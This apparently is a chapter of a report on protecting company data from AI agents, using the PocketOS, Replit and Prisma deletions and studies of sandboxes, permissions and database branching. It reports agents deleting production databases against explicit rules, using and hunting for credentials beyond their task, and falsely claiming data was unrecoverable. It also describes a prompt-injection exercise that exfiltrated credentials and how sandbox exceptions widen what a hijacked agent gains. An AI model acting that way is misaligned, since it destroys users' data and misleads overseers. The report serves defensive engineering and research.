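Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and both Cursor's built-in prompt and the project's rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although the press treated it as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training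 data and the conversation. It is clearer that the agent overreached by using a credential meant for something else and was wrong about what the volume contained.

Railway published its reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, four days after the deletion. The two accounts agree on the order of events but disagree on most other points.

| Point at issue | Crane, 25 April | Railway, from 28 April |
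|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full powers, and nothing warned of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the process didn't make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | No confirmation and no limit by environment | An old endpoint lacked the 48-hour delay that the dashboard had |
| The backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | They only looked unavailable, and separate off-site copies existed |
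| The recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Data restored 30 minutes after Crane reached the chief executive |

Press reports also disagree about the timing. Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) date the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's post of 25 April saying it happened "yesterday afternoon". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery with the date 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference.

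The often repeated figure of 30 hours is the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup, without any later bookings. Its full data was gone for about two days. Chandler (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* on 4 May that the company had recovered from the old backup, but this was a temporary fix. Crane had already announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that it was back "apparently in full".

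Railway's 30-minute figure needs context, because Crane says he publicly alerted the chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket.

Cursor seems to have made no public statement. Tom's Hardware had seen none from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Leib had asked both for comment. Crane therefore compared the incident with Cursor's earlier statements. Its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop tool calls from destroying production environments, and in December 2025 an employee had acknowledged a critical bug in how the editor enforced its planning mode.

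#### Which permission would have helped

Each side is partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says a project token can be narrowed to one environment. A token for staging alone could not have deleted production storage. However, these limits restrict where a token works, and Crane also complained about what it can do there. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains. If its domains belonged to production, a token for the production environment would apparently still have allowed the deletion. Railway does offer finer permissions through a login system for outside apps.

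Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. It had reason to know earlier that these deletions lacked the delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard.

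The company also recommends its own MCP connector, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" there is too strong. The PocketOS agent didn't use a connector for the deletion, and any agent that can read a powerful token from a file can bypass a well-designed connector in the same way.

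*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) quotes two security executives who disagree about whether access control failed. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks it did, while Nicole Carignan of Darktrace says it did not and blames guardrails that the agent could ignore. Both companies sell security products. Railway's access control worked as designed when it accepted a valid token, but the token carried far more authority than anyone at PocketOS had meant to grant. Guccione adds that even with a well-scoped token, the agent could still have acted on a guess within that scope.

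Chandler reports a case similar to PocketOS, in which an agent running on Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club in March while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, got the data back from Amazon's cloud service within 24 hours. He then turned on deletion protection, a setting that prevents a resource from being deleted until someone turns it off. Deletion protection only helps if the agent's credentials don't allow it to change that setting.

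### Why least privilege is hard for agents

Crane's token broke the principle of least privilege, the long-standing rule that a program should have only the rights its job requires. Applying the rule requires knowing the job in advance, which is mostly possible for a phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose permissions when writing it and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent works out its steps as it goes, from a request in ordinary language, so there is no fixed program to inspect.

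One example is a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that the team is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes again. By then the agent has read text from the page, which may contain planted instructions, so letting the model set its own new permissions is risky. Clearing everything the agent has read is safe, but the agent then loses the context of the work.

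Many requests are also vague. If a manager tells the accounts agent to sort out Marlow Print's complaint, the agent might need an invoice and a payment record, or it might need last year's emails and permission to correct an address. The company can grant enough access for the widest version of the task, which gives the agent more than it needs on most days, or it can grant the minimum and accept that the agent will sometimes stop halfway with an error. An error can also cause trouble. After a login problem, the PocketOS agent looked for another credential. Ji and colleagues define excess privilege as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, but concede that this set is often unknown in advance.

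The people who set up agents may not be able to judge permissions either. Tenable notes that Copilot Studio lets any employee build an agent with access to business data. Railway once served mostly engineers but says its customers now have a much wider range of experience. Even Crane, a software founder, stored a token without knowing what it could do.

These difficulties depend on the agent's work. An accounts agent does the same few tasks every day, so an administrator can set its permissions once and adjust them when something fails. A coding agent might fix a page layout in the morning and move a database in the afternoon, so an administrator can't list in advance the permissions it will need.

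### Narrowing permissions for each task

Researchers have started to build systems that adjust permissions to the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *SkillScope* for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users download to teach an agent a new job. They found a skill for tracking hours of concentrated work. When a user requests a chart of the past week, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the user's computer and command history.

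SkillScope treats an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task can succeed without it. The same action can therefore be acceptable for one request and excessive for another. The system works in three stages:

1. It maps the skill's written instructions and its code into one graph of actions, and picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It generates realistic user requests from the graph and checks whether each request authorises the suspicious action. It also runs the skill again with that action removed. If the essential steps remain and the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary.
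3. It rewrites the skill so that the excessive action no longer runs by default and becomes available only for tasks that call for it.

On 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged, the system achieved an F1 score of 94.53%. This score combines the share of flagged skills that were over-privileged with the share of over-privileged skills that the system flagged. The researchers then ran the system on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, nearly one in ten of all the skills scanned. In a separate test, the rewritten skills performed 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions, and every legitimate task still succeeded.

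That is a large reduction with little loss of usefulness, although about one excessive action in nine still ran. The method also depends on having a skill to examine beforehand. Wu and colleagues designed it against careless or malicious publishers of skills, so it would not have predicted the PocketOS deletion, which the agent improvised. It also does not address text planted in an email that arrives after the skill has passed inspection.

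SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, monitors the agent while it runs. An administrator labels each agent, tool and data source, and the system applies fixed policies to allow a sequence of calls, ask for the user's consent or block it. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded, and the protected agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its rights only when hostile input causes it to, so the design does not account for the agent's own mistakes or overreach.

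Per-task permissions could in principle stop failure B. When the payment to Marlow Print clears, the company's software could let the agent update only that supplier's invoices, and only for that task. An attempt to close a Marlow Paints invoice would then fail. For this to work, the software has to take the supplier's identity from the payment record. If the agent chooses which supplier the permission covers, it can confuse the two suppliers again and receive permission to update the wrong supplier's invoices.

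## Sandboxes around the agent's program

A process sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's program can reach, whereas database permissions limit what an account can do to records. Coding agents rely on sandboxes most, because they do much of their work through shell commands, which tell the operating system to start other programs. One shell command can build a product, install a package or erase a folder.

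### How the operating system refuses a request

Suppose a coding agent builds a project that depends on a package containing malicious code. The code tries to alter a startup file in the developer's home folder and then send the developer's access keys to a stranger's server. In the sandbox that Anthropic supplies with Claude Code, the attempt would run like this:

1. The agent's software starts the build inside the sandbox. Every program that the build starts inherits the same limits.
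2. The malicious code asks the operating system to open the startup file for writing. The file is outside the permitted folders, so the operating system returns an error.
3. The code reads the keys, because the default settings let commands read almost every file on the computer.
4. The code tries to contact the server. It has no direct route to the network and can reach only a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list. The server isn't on the list, so the connection waits for approval. If the developer declines, the keys stay on the machine.

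Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out keys it had read. If only the network were restricted, the agent could change the files that keep it inside the sandbox and then give itself network access.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same design with different defaults, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out.

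| Default setting | Claude Code | Codex on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Folders open to changes | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network | Each new address needs approval | Off |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after approval | The agent asks for approval to go beyond the sandbox |
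| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Both products also protect some of their own settings inside the project folder, so that one command can't loosen the rules for the next. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, the agent runs its commands without one. A separate setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

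Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise at the company in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing a buried instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, checks that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach work in such a case.

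Sandboxes also save time, because an agent can work inside the boundary without stopping to ask for permission. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure any change in accidents, and it comes from programmers, whose agents mostly run commands on local files. The reduction would probably be much smaller for an agent that works mainly through connectors.

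### Containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's connectors and its tools for reading and editing files run outside it. Anthropic compares this arrangement with several that enclose the whole agent.

| Arrangement | What runs inside | What separates it from the computer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands | Rules that the computer's own operating system enforces | File tools and connectors stay outside |
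| Sandbox runtime | The whole agent program and any connectors it starts | The same kind of rules | Needs configuring first, and is still a preview |
| Container | The whole agent program | Its own view of files and the network | Someone must choose which folders and credentials to put inside |
| Virtual machine | The whole agent program | Its own kernel, the core of an operating system | Slower to start and harder to monitor |

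A virtual machine gives the strongest separation, because a program inside it doesn't share a kernel with the computer outside. Anthropic recommends one when a company's security policy requires that level of separation. For an agent that runs unattended with its permission prompts switched off, Anthropic accepts a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, but not the built-in sandbox alone.

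OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers. During each job's setup, the container can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off by default.

Running an agent in a virtual machine has practical drawbacks, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The first version ran everything inside a virtual machine, so any failure at startup left the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on logs exported afterwards.

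Anthropic also moved connectors that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it, and some couldn't communicate with the local programs they needed, such as databases.

No arrangement is unbreakable, and agents at leading laboratories, Anthropic among them, got out of test environments in 2026.

### The connector acts on data elsewhere

The main limit of a sandbox for company data is that it encloses a program on one computer, while the system of record usually runs on another. An agent can therefore change company data without breaking out of the sandbox. When it marks an invoice paid, a connector logs in to the database with real credentials and sends the request, and the database makes the change. No protected file on the agent's computer changes.

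If the connector runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox's rules don't apply to the requests it sends. If it runs inside, the operating system or proxy allows the connection because the address is permitted. A request to look up one invoice and a request to delete every invoice can go to the same address, and by default Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic.

Security researchers call this a semantic gap: the part of the system that enforces a rule lacks the information needed to judge the action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same problem in agents that operate a web browser. A rule about clicks and keystrokes makes little sense, because the same click can do different things on different pages. One research system, ceLLMate, therefore applies its rules to the web requests that clicks produce, with help from the people who run the website.

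Anthropic closes part of this gap for code hosting. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy built for the code-hosting service holds the user's real credential outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each request before attaching the credential, for example to confirm that the agent is sending changes only to the branch set for the session. A general network proxy isn't built to make similar checks on changes to a company's invoices.

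Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is still worthwhile. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment offers. In one earlier design, Anthropic ran such code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading the model to read its environment. Moving credentials out of the sandbox prevents their theft, but the agent can still misuse them through any request that the proxy or connector accepts.

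Codex uses approval for connectors instead. The agent must always ask before using a tool that the connector labels as destructive, but these labels can be missing or wrong.

An agent can also reach production data through an ordinary command if its environment has access to that data. Anthropic says its internal incident log includes attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. A sandbox could stop these by leaving the database off its list of allowed addresses, provided the agent had no legitimate work there.

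### The accounts agent in a sandbox

Suppose the company runs the accounts agent in a container where it can write only to its own folder and reach only the model, the mailbox and the connector for the accounts database. The connector's database role can still update both invoices and bank details.

In failure A, the forged email arrives in the mailbox that the agent is supposed to read. The agent then calls the connector's tool for updating a supplier. The container allows the connection, the connector logs in, and the database saves the attacker's account number.

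Failure B gets past the sandbox in the same way. The agent's request to mark the wrong supplier's invoice as paid uses the same files and network addresses as a correct request, and differs only in the invoice number.

The container does block other attacks on this agent. Planted text can't make the agent install a program elsewhere on the computer or upload the invoice table to an unlisted server. It can still make the agent email the table to someone, because the agent sends notices to suppliers from the same mailbox.

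### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Sandboxes are a better match for an agent's mistakes with local files, and a systematic study of those mistakes suggests how well sandboxes work in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issue trackers supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's vulnerability database. The reports covered 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The study excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

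They counted 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated damage. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its output. A report could have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions ignored or lost (56), prompt injection (21) |
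| The agent's software | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| The user | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80), prompts that didn't show a command's effects (31) |

In public reports, wrong actions outnumber prompt injections by about six to one. The true ratio may be lower, because people notice a missing folder sooner than a stolen password. The reports also can't show how often agents cause damage, since people rarely post about sessions that went well. Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, which a sandbox's limit on writing should help prevent. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone.

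Sandboxes that were too restrictive or too permissive contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked test suites, builds or access to a graphics processor. The software then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. Others gave agents access to too much, so agents could still delete project files or leak credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox.

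#### A file system that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their version, YoloFS, has three parts:

- Staging puts every change in a separate store. The agent sees its changes as if they had happened, but the real files stay as they were until the user reviews the list and accepts it. The agent can't accept its own changes.
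- Snapshots record the state after each command. The agent gets a summary of the files that the command created, altered or deleted, and can return to an earlier state.
- Progressive permission covers actions that no one can undo, such as reading a secret. When a command touches a path with no settled rule, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that path.

The researchers first tested this on 11 small projects where a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Claude Code by itself let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the remaining three, but they were still in staging, where a user could have rejected them. Codex asked every time for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, but its requests didn't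 mention the hidden damage.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS improved on Claude Code's usual prompts but not on every sandbox.

These results are promising but come from easy conditions. The projects with hidden damage had between 10 and 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion easy to spot, and the tests didn't measure whether real users would catch what the agent missed. One of the three missed cases is particularly relevant to company data. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but assumed it was part of the job. An accounts agent reviewing its own work in failure B would see an invoice change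 from open to paid, which is the change it meant to make.

YoloFS also can't hold back a change to a remote database, because the connector's message takes effect as soon as the database accepts it. The researchers think the same principles could apply to other data storage systems, and an isolated copy of the database offers something similar for records.

### The upkeep of exceptions

A sandbox may need to be reconfigured when the agent's work changes. In its post on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. OpenAI met the same problem when it built the Windows sandbox for Codex. It had to limit file writes enough to be safe, but not so much that the agent would constantly ask for approval.

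Most database drivers, the software libraries that programs use to connect to a database, ignore the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox, so they can't connect even to permitted addresses. This protects a production database from any script the agent writes, but it also blocks a developer's legitimate script. Anthropic advises exempting that script from the sandbox and requiring approval each time it runs. The exempt script has the developer's full access to files and the network, so if the agent can edit it, the developer has to reread it before each approval.

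Each kind of exception gives a hijacked agent something more to use:

| Exception | Why a team adds it | What an injected agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Another writable folder | A tool stores its settings there | The ability to alter whatever other programs load from that folder |
| Another network address | A package or service lives there | Every function that the service offers |
| A command outside the sandbox | The tool can't work inside | Everything that the tool can do with the user's own access |

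The risk of letting an agent reach a network address is easy to underestimate. Anthropic treated the approved addresses for Cowork as safe until an outside researcher showed that files could leave through one of them. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant" and has added a proxy that rejects requests made with anyone else's credentials. Even approving a company's own hosting provider is risky, since the PocketOS deletion was a single request to such a provider.

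Exceptions also tend to accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April and found that 16 let users set boundaries of this kind. Each click on "always allow" widened the boundary, and no product had a principled way to narrow it. Wang and colleagues attribute the Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to a configuration that gave a development task write access to production.

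Claude Code now has a feature that partly solves this problem. In auto mode, the agent can list the extra addresses that a command needs, and a second model reviews the list along with the command. If the second model approves, the addresses are open only while that command runs. This keeps the permanent list short but relies on the second model's judgement.

Companies can also manage the list of network addresses centrally. OpenAI does this for its own staff's use of Codex, with a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code also lets an administrator lock the list. It has no equivalent lock on commands exempt from the sandbox or on extra writable folders, so developers can still add those in their personal settings even where the company requires a sandbox.

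## Test copies and branches of the data

A sandbox around the agent's program can't stop a connector from changing a database outside the sandbox. A company can protect that database by giving the agent a test copy or branch to change instead. The agent can then have full write access to that copy or branch, including permission to delete, and its mistakes there won't change production data.

### Three kinds of copy

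A staging copy is a separate database in a test environment. Developers fill it with invented, masked or old records and try out changes there first. Over time it becomes less like the real data. An update may work on 500 complete test invoices and fail in production, where a few invoices from an older system have no date.

A full clone contains everything in the production database at one moment. A team can make one by exporting the whole database and loading it elsewhere, but this takes more time and storage as the database grows. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study of database branching, describes a faster method in PostgreSQL 18. This method needs a file system that can share storage between copies, and it works only within one PostgreSQL installation. It also requires every user of the source database to disconnect while it runs, and few companies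 can disconnect their customers whenever an agent needs a test copy.

A branch starts as a set of references to production's storage, with no copied rows. When the agent changes a row in the branch, the system writes a new version of the block that holds it. The branch then uses the new version, while production keeps using the old one. Engineers call this copy-on-write.

| Copy | What it contains | Cost of making one | Main weakness |
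|---|---|---|---|
| Staging copy | Invented, masked or old records | Low once the environment exists | Differs from production |
| Full clone | All production data at one moment | Grows with the database | Slow to make, so teams seldom refresh it |
| Branch | All production data at one moment, in shared storage | Small even for a large database | Needs a database system that supports branching |

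Like read-only access, clones and branches protect against damage but not theft, because they contain real records. A team that also wants to prevent leaks has to mask the data.

### One branch from creation to merge

Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database:

1. The agent creates a branch, B1, from production. In Neon, the system marks a position in the database's running log of changes. In Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control program Git, it creates a new pointer to a saved version.
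2. The agent adds a "tier" column in B1. It then creates a second branch, B2, from B1 and fills in the tiers there from customers' payment histories.
3. Test queries on B2 show almost every customer in the lowest tier, because the agent chose poor thresholds.
4. The agent goes back to B1, which has the new column but no tiers, and creates B3. It fills in the tiers with better thresholds, and the tests pass.
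5. The agent merges B3 into production and deletes the other branches.

A database transaction can also undo work, but it suits short jobs. A transaction that stays open for hours stops the database from clearing out old row versions. Transactions also don't let the agent keep two alternatives side by side to compare.

Some products can't merge a tested change into production. Neon, for example, has no built-in way to compare or merge branches, so a team has to repeat the change on production. To add a new column, the team can run the same script again. Repeating 300 corrections to individual invoices is much harder, because someone has to export the changed rows or the agent has to redo the work on production, where it may make a new mistake.

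### Replit's shared database

Without a separate test copy, an agent's mistakes can reach production data. In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, reports that the agent then deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The deletion happened during a code freeze, after the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters not to change anything.

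SaaStr says the biggest cause was a different one, that the development version and the live app shared a database. This had never occurred to the company. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands, which could reach only live records. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. SaaStr did restore it, but says the false claim nearly stopped the company from trying.

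On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and production databases automatically, TechTarget reported. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described the feature as a beta that would reach all users within weeks. According to SaaStr, Replit also added one-click restore, a planning mode and access for the agent to Replit's own documentation. SaaStr believes the separation would have prevented its loss, but points out that a user still couldn't enforce a real code freeze.

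Replit's current rules, in *Development and production*, are stricter than that first promise. The agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a replica. It works on the development database, and Replit applies changes in table structure to production when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, the user can test the app on a temporary copy of production that already has those changes.

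When a user copied an app on Replit's older system, the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used one database. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after SaaStr's loss. Replit's two managed databases offer no protection when an app uses an outside database whose address and password the user has saved in the app's settings.

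### A live database in the place of a disposable one

The second incident began with a feature of Prisma, a tool developers use to manage a database's structure from their code. The feature, called a shadow database, is meant to make changes safer. Older versions of Prisma plan a change by replaying all earlier changes in this scratch database. Prisma's *Shadow database* lists detecting possible data loss as one of the feature's purposes. Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but some hosting services don't allow that, so the developer has to supply the address of a database to use.

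Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a developer's Supabase database on 28 July 2026 when it gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

The developer wrote on Reddit that they had tried Claude Code and that it wiped the database "within 10 mins". They had built the project with weaker models, which had never done this. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives more details from the post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems without asking. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated folder of changes, so most came back empty, and those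 for blog posts and access keys weren't recreated. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

This was a simple hallucinated action, since the agent was wrong about which database an address belonged to. If it had held only the address of a test copy, the same command would have emptied that copy instead. The PocketOS agent also started in a test environment and had a credential that reached production.

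Prisma responded two days later with *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), which argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents, because the tools offer destructive commands and rely on warnings that agents bypass. Prisma 8, the version the post promotes, has no shadow database. It plans a change by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. Each database stores a marker of its current version, and a change planned for one version won't run on another.

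The redesign prevents the exact mistake made in July. The marker is a weaker protection, because production and a test copy at the same version both pass the check. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds production credentials from opening its own connection. The company plans a service that would run changes for the agent, first on a duplicate of production if the user wants, so the agent never needs those credentials.

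### What BranchBench measured

Agents may need far more branches than human developers do. In tree search, an agent can try a sequence of actions, score the result, then go back and try another. Ang and colleagues cite a test of command-line tasks in which tree search raised an agent's success rate from 3.4% to 30.6%. Each attempt needs its own version of the data, so one task can produce thousands of branches, some lasting only milliseconds.

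BranchBench simulates five kinds of work on a database of warehouses, customers and orders:

- In software development, several agents change the table structure, fill in data and run tests.
- In failure reproduction, one agent replays parts of a transaction log on fresh branches until it finds the transaction that caused an error.
- In data cleaning, agents try different repairs for missing or suspicious values and compare the results.
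- In tree search, agents look for the cheapest way to assign orders to warehouses, one order at a time.
- In simulation, 1,000 agents each play out one possible future, such as 30 days of orders, and a final query combines the outcomes.

In each step, an agent creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes the branch. The researchers tested Neon, DoltgreSQL (a version of Dolt that works with PostgreSQL programs), Xata, Tiger Data and two methods built into PostgreSQL. No system finished all five workloads within the limit of two hours each.

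| Workload | Steps | Completed by Neon | Completed by DoltgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon completed about 3% of the tree search and DoltgreSQL 17%. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast, but its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at once. Neon was also 25 times slower than DoltgreSQL at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. DoltgreSQL runs all its branches in one process and creates them almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. In the simulation, it slowed so much that it didn't shut down properly at the time limit, so the researchers couldn't count its steps.

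The others did worse. Xata and Tiger Data took far longer to create a branch, and Xata's staff switched off the researchers' access during the tests. PostgreSQL's own methods could run only the two workloads that discard each branch immediately.

These figures date from April 2026, and newer systems have addressed part of the problem. *Git4Data* (September 2026) describes a database that ran BranchBench workloads on about 47 million rows. In the simulation, 1,000 agents each created a branch, and branching added negligible overhead. The bottleneck was the agents' shared processing and disk capacity. The tree search used only five agents and 20 steps, so the result doesn't show that Git4Data would finish the original 1,000-step version.

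The slowdowns matter most to companies whose agents explore many alternatives. They would hardly affect an accounts agent that collects a day's updates in one branch. However, clerks work in an invoices table all day, which would cause a problem that the benchmark leaves out. Ang and colleagues assume that nobody else uses the database during the agent's task.

### Copying the agent's surroundings

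An agent also works with files, running programs and values in memory, and these have to match the data. In their position paper, Ang and colleagues describe an agent that inspects a database from a Python program and tries out different table structures. If the agent branches only the database, the program still has the old structure in memory, and if it branches only the program, every version changes the same database.

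The Columbia group built Checkpoint-lite, a tool that saves the state of the whole environment and uses a component's built-in branching where it exists. In preliminary results, saving the file system alone took 66 milliseconds regardless of its size. A container took 11.21 seconds to save 2 GB. With 1 GB of memory and files together, Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing method. The group tested its own tool, so results may differ on other workloads, but a delay of a second or two is short enough for an agent to save its state before each risky command.

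### Bauplan's branch, check and merge

Bauplan sells a data platform built around branches. The platform is a lakehouse, a store of large tables for analysis. Customers use it to run pipelines, which are chains of steps that build new tables from existing ones. Tagliabue and Greco, who both work at Bauplan, explain in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) how an agent can repair a broken pipeline without endangering production.

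Each run of a pipeline starts on a temporary branch. If every step succeeds, the platform merges the branch, and all the new tables appear in production at once. If a step fails, nothing merges, and users continue to see the previous tables. The platform merges an agent's repair only if it also passes a verifier, a short program written by the data's owner that checks the branch and returns yes or no. The owner can also withhold permission to merge, so that a person has to review the change.

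Tagliabue and Greco deliberately broke a pipeline with two incompatible software packages. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, created test branches and repaired the pipeline. GPT-5-mini failed to repair it, but production was unaffected. They present this single staged fault as proof that the design can work, not as a measurement. Their answer to whether an agent could still publish a hidden error is "no more than humans can", but that depends entirely on how good the verifier is.

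*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports production figures for the branching layer of the same platform. Three of the six authors work at Bauplan. Customers have run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of branches. Creating a branch takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, even at hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. About ten in 100,000 attempted merges run into a conflict.

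That conflict rate is low because pipelines generate the tables from code, and two merges conflict only when people or agents change the same code at the same time. In a system of record, clerks, customers and agents edit individual rows, so a company shouldn't expect the same rate there.

Sheng and colleagues also found a gap in their design when they checked it with a formal model. Suppose a pipeline fails after updating the first of three tables, and its branch stays open so that someone can investigate. If a second agent branches from it and later merges into production, production ends up with one new table and two old ones. The researchers could forbid agents to branch from a branch, but agents have good uses for that, so the researchers left the problem for later work.

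### What a branch cannot hold

Deleting a branch undoes changes to the data in it, but it doesn't recall an email, reverse a bank transfer or cancel an order that the agent placed with another company. If the accounts agent is working on a branch and emails Marlow Paints to say that its payment is on the way, Marlow Paints will still have the email after the branch is deleted.

A test copy can itself cause effects outside the test environment. Suppose a company clones its payments database along with a queue of approved transfers, and the test environment has the real bank credentials. Running the payment program there may send every transfer a second time. A test environment should have either its own credentials for outside services or none at all.

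Ang and colleagues see two ways to include outside services in an agent's trials. The services could offer versions of themselves that an agent can branch, or the environment could imitate the services, for example by replaying recorded responses. A payment company's test mode is a limited form of the first. But few outside services have any reason to let a customer's agent return them to an earlier state, and an imitation can't show how a real supplier will respond.

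Bauplan avoids the problem by giving pipeline code no internet access. This works because a pipeline only turns tables into other tables. An accounts agent has to notify suppliers, so the company needs to delay its messages instead of blocking them. The agent could write each notice to a table in its branch, and a separate program could send only the notices that reach production. The company would also have to remove the agent's access to the mail server. Suppliers would wait longer for an answer.

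### The decision at the merge

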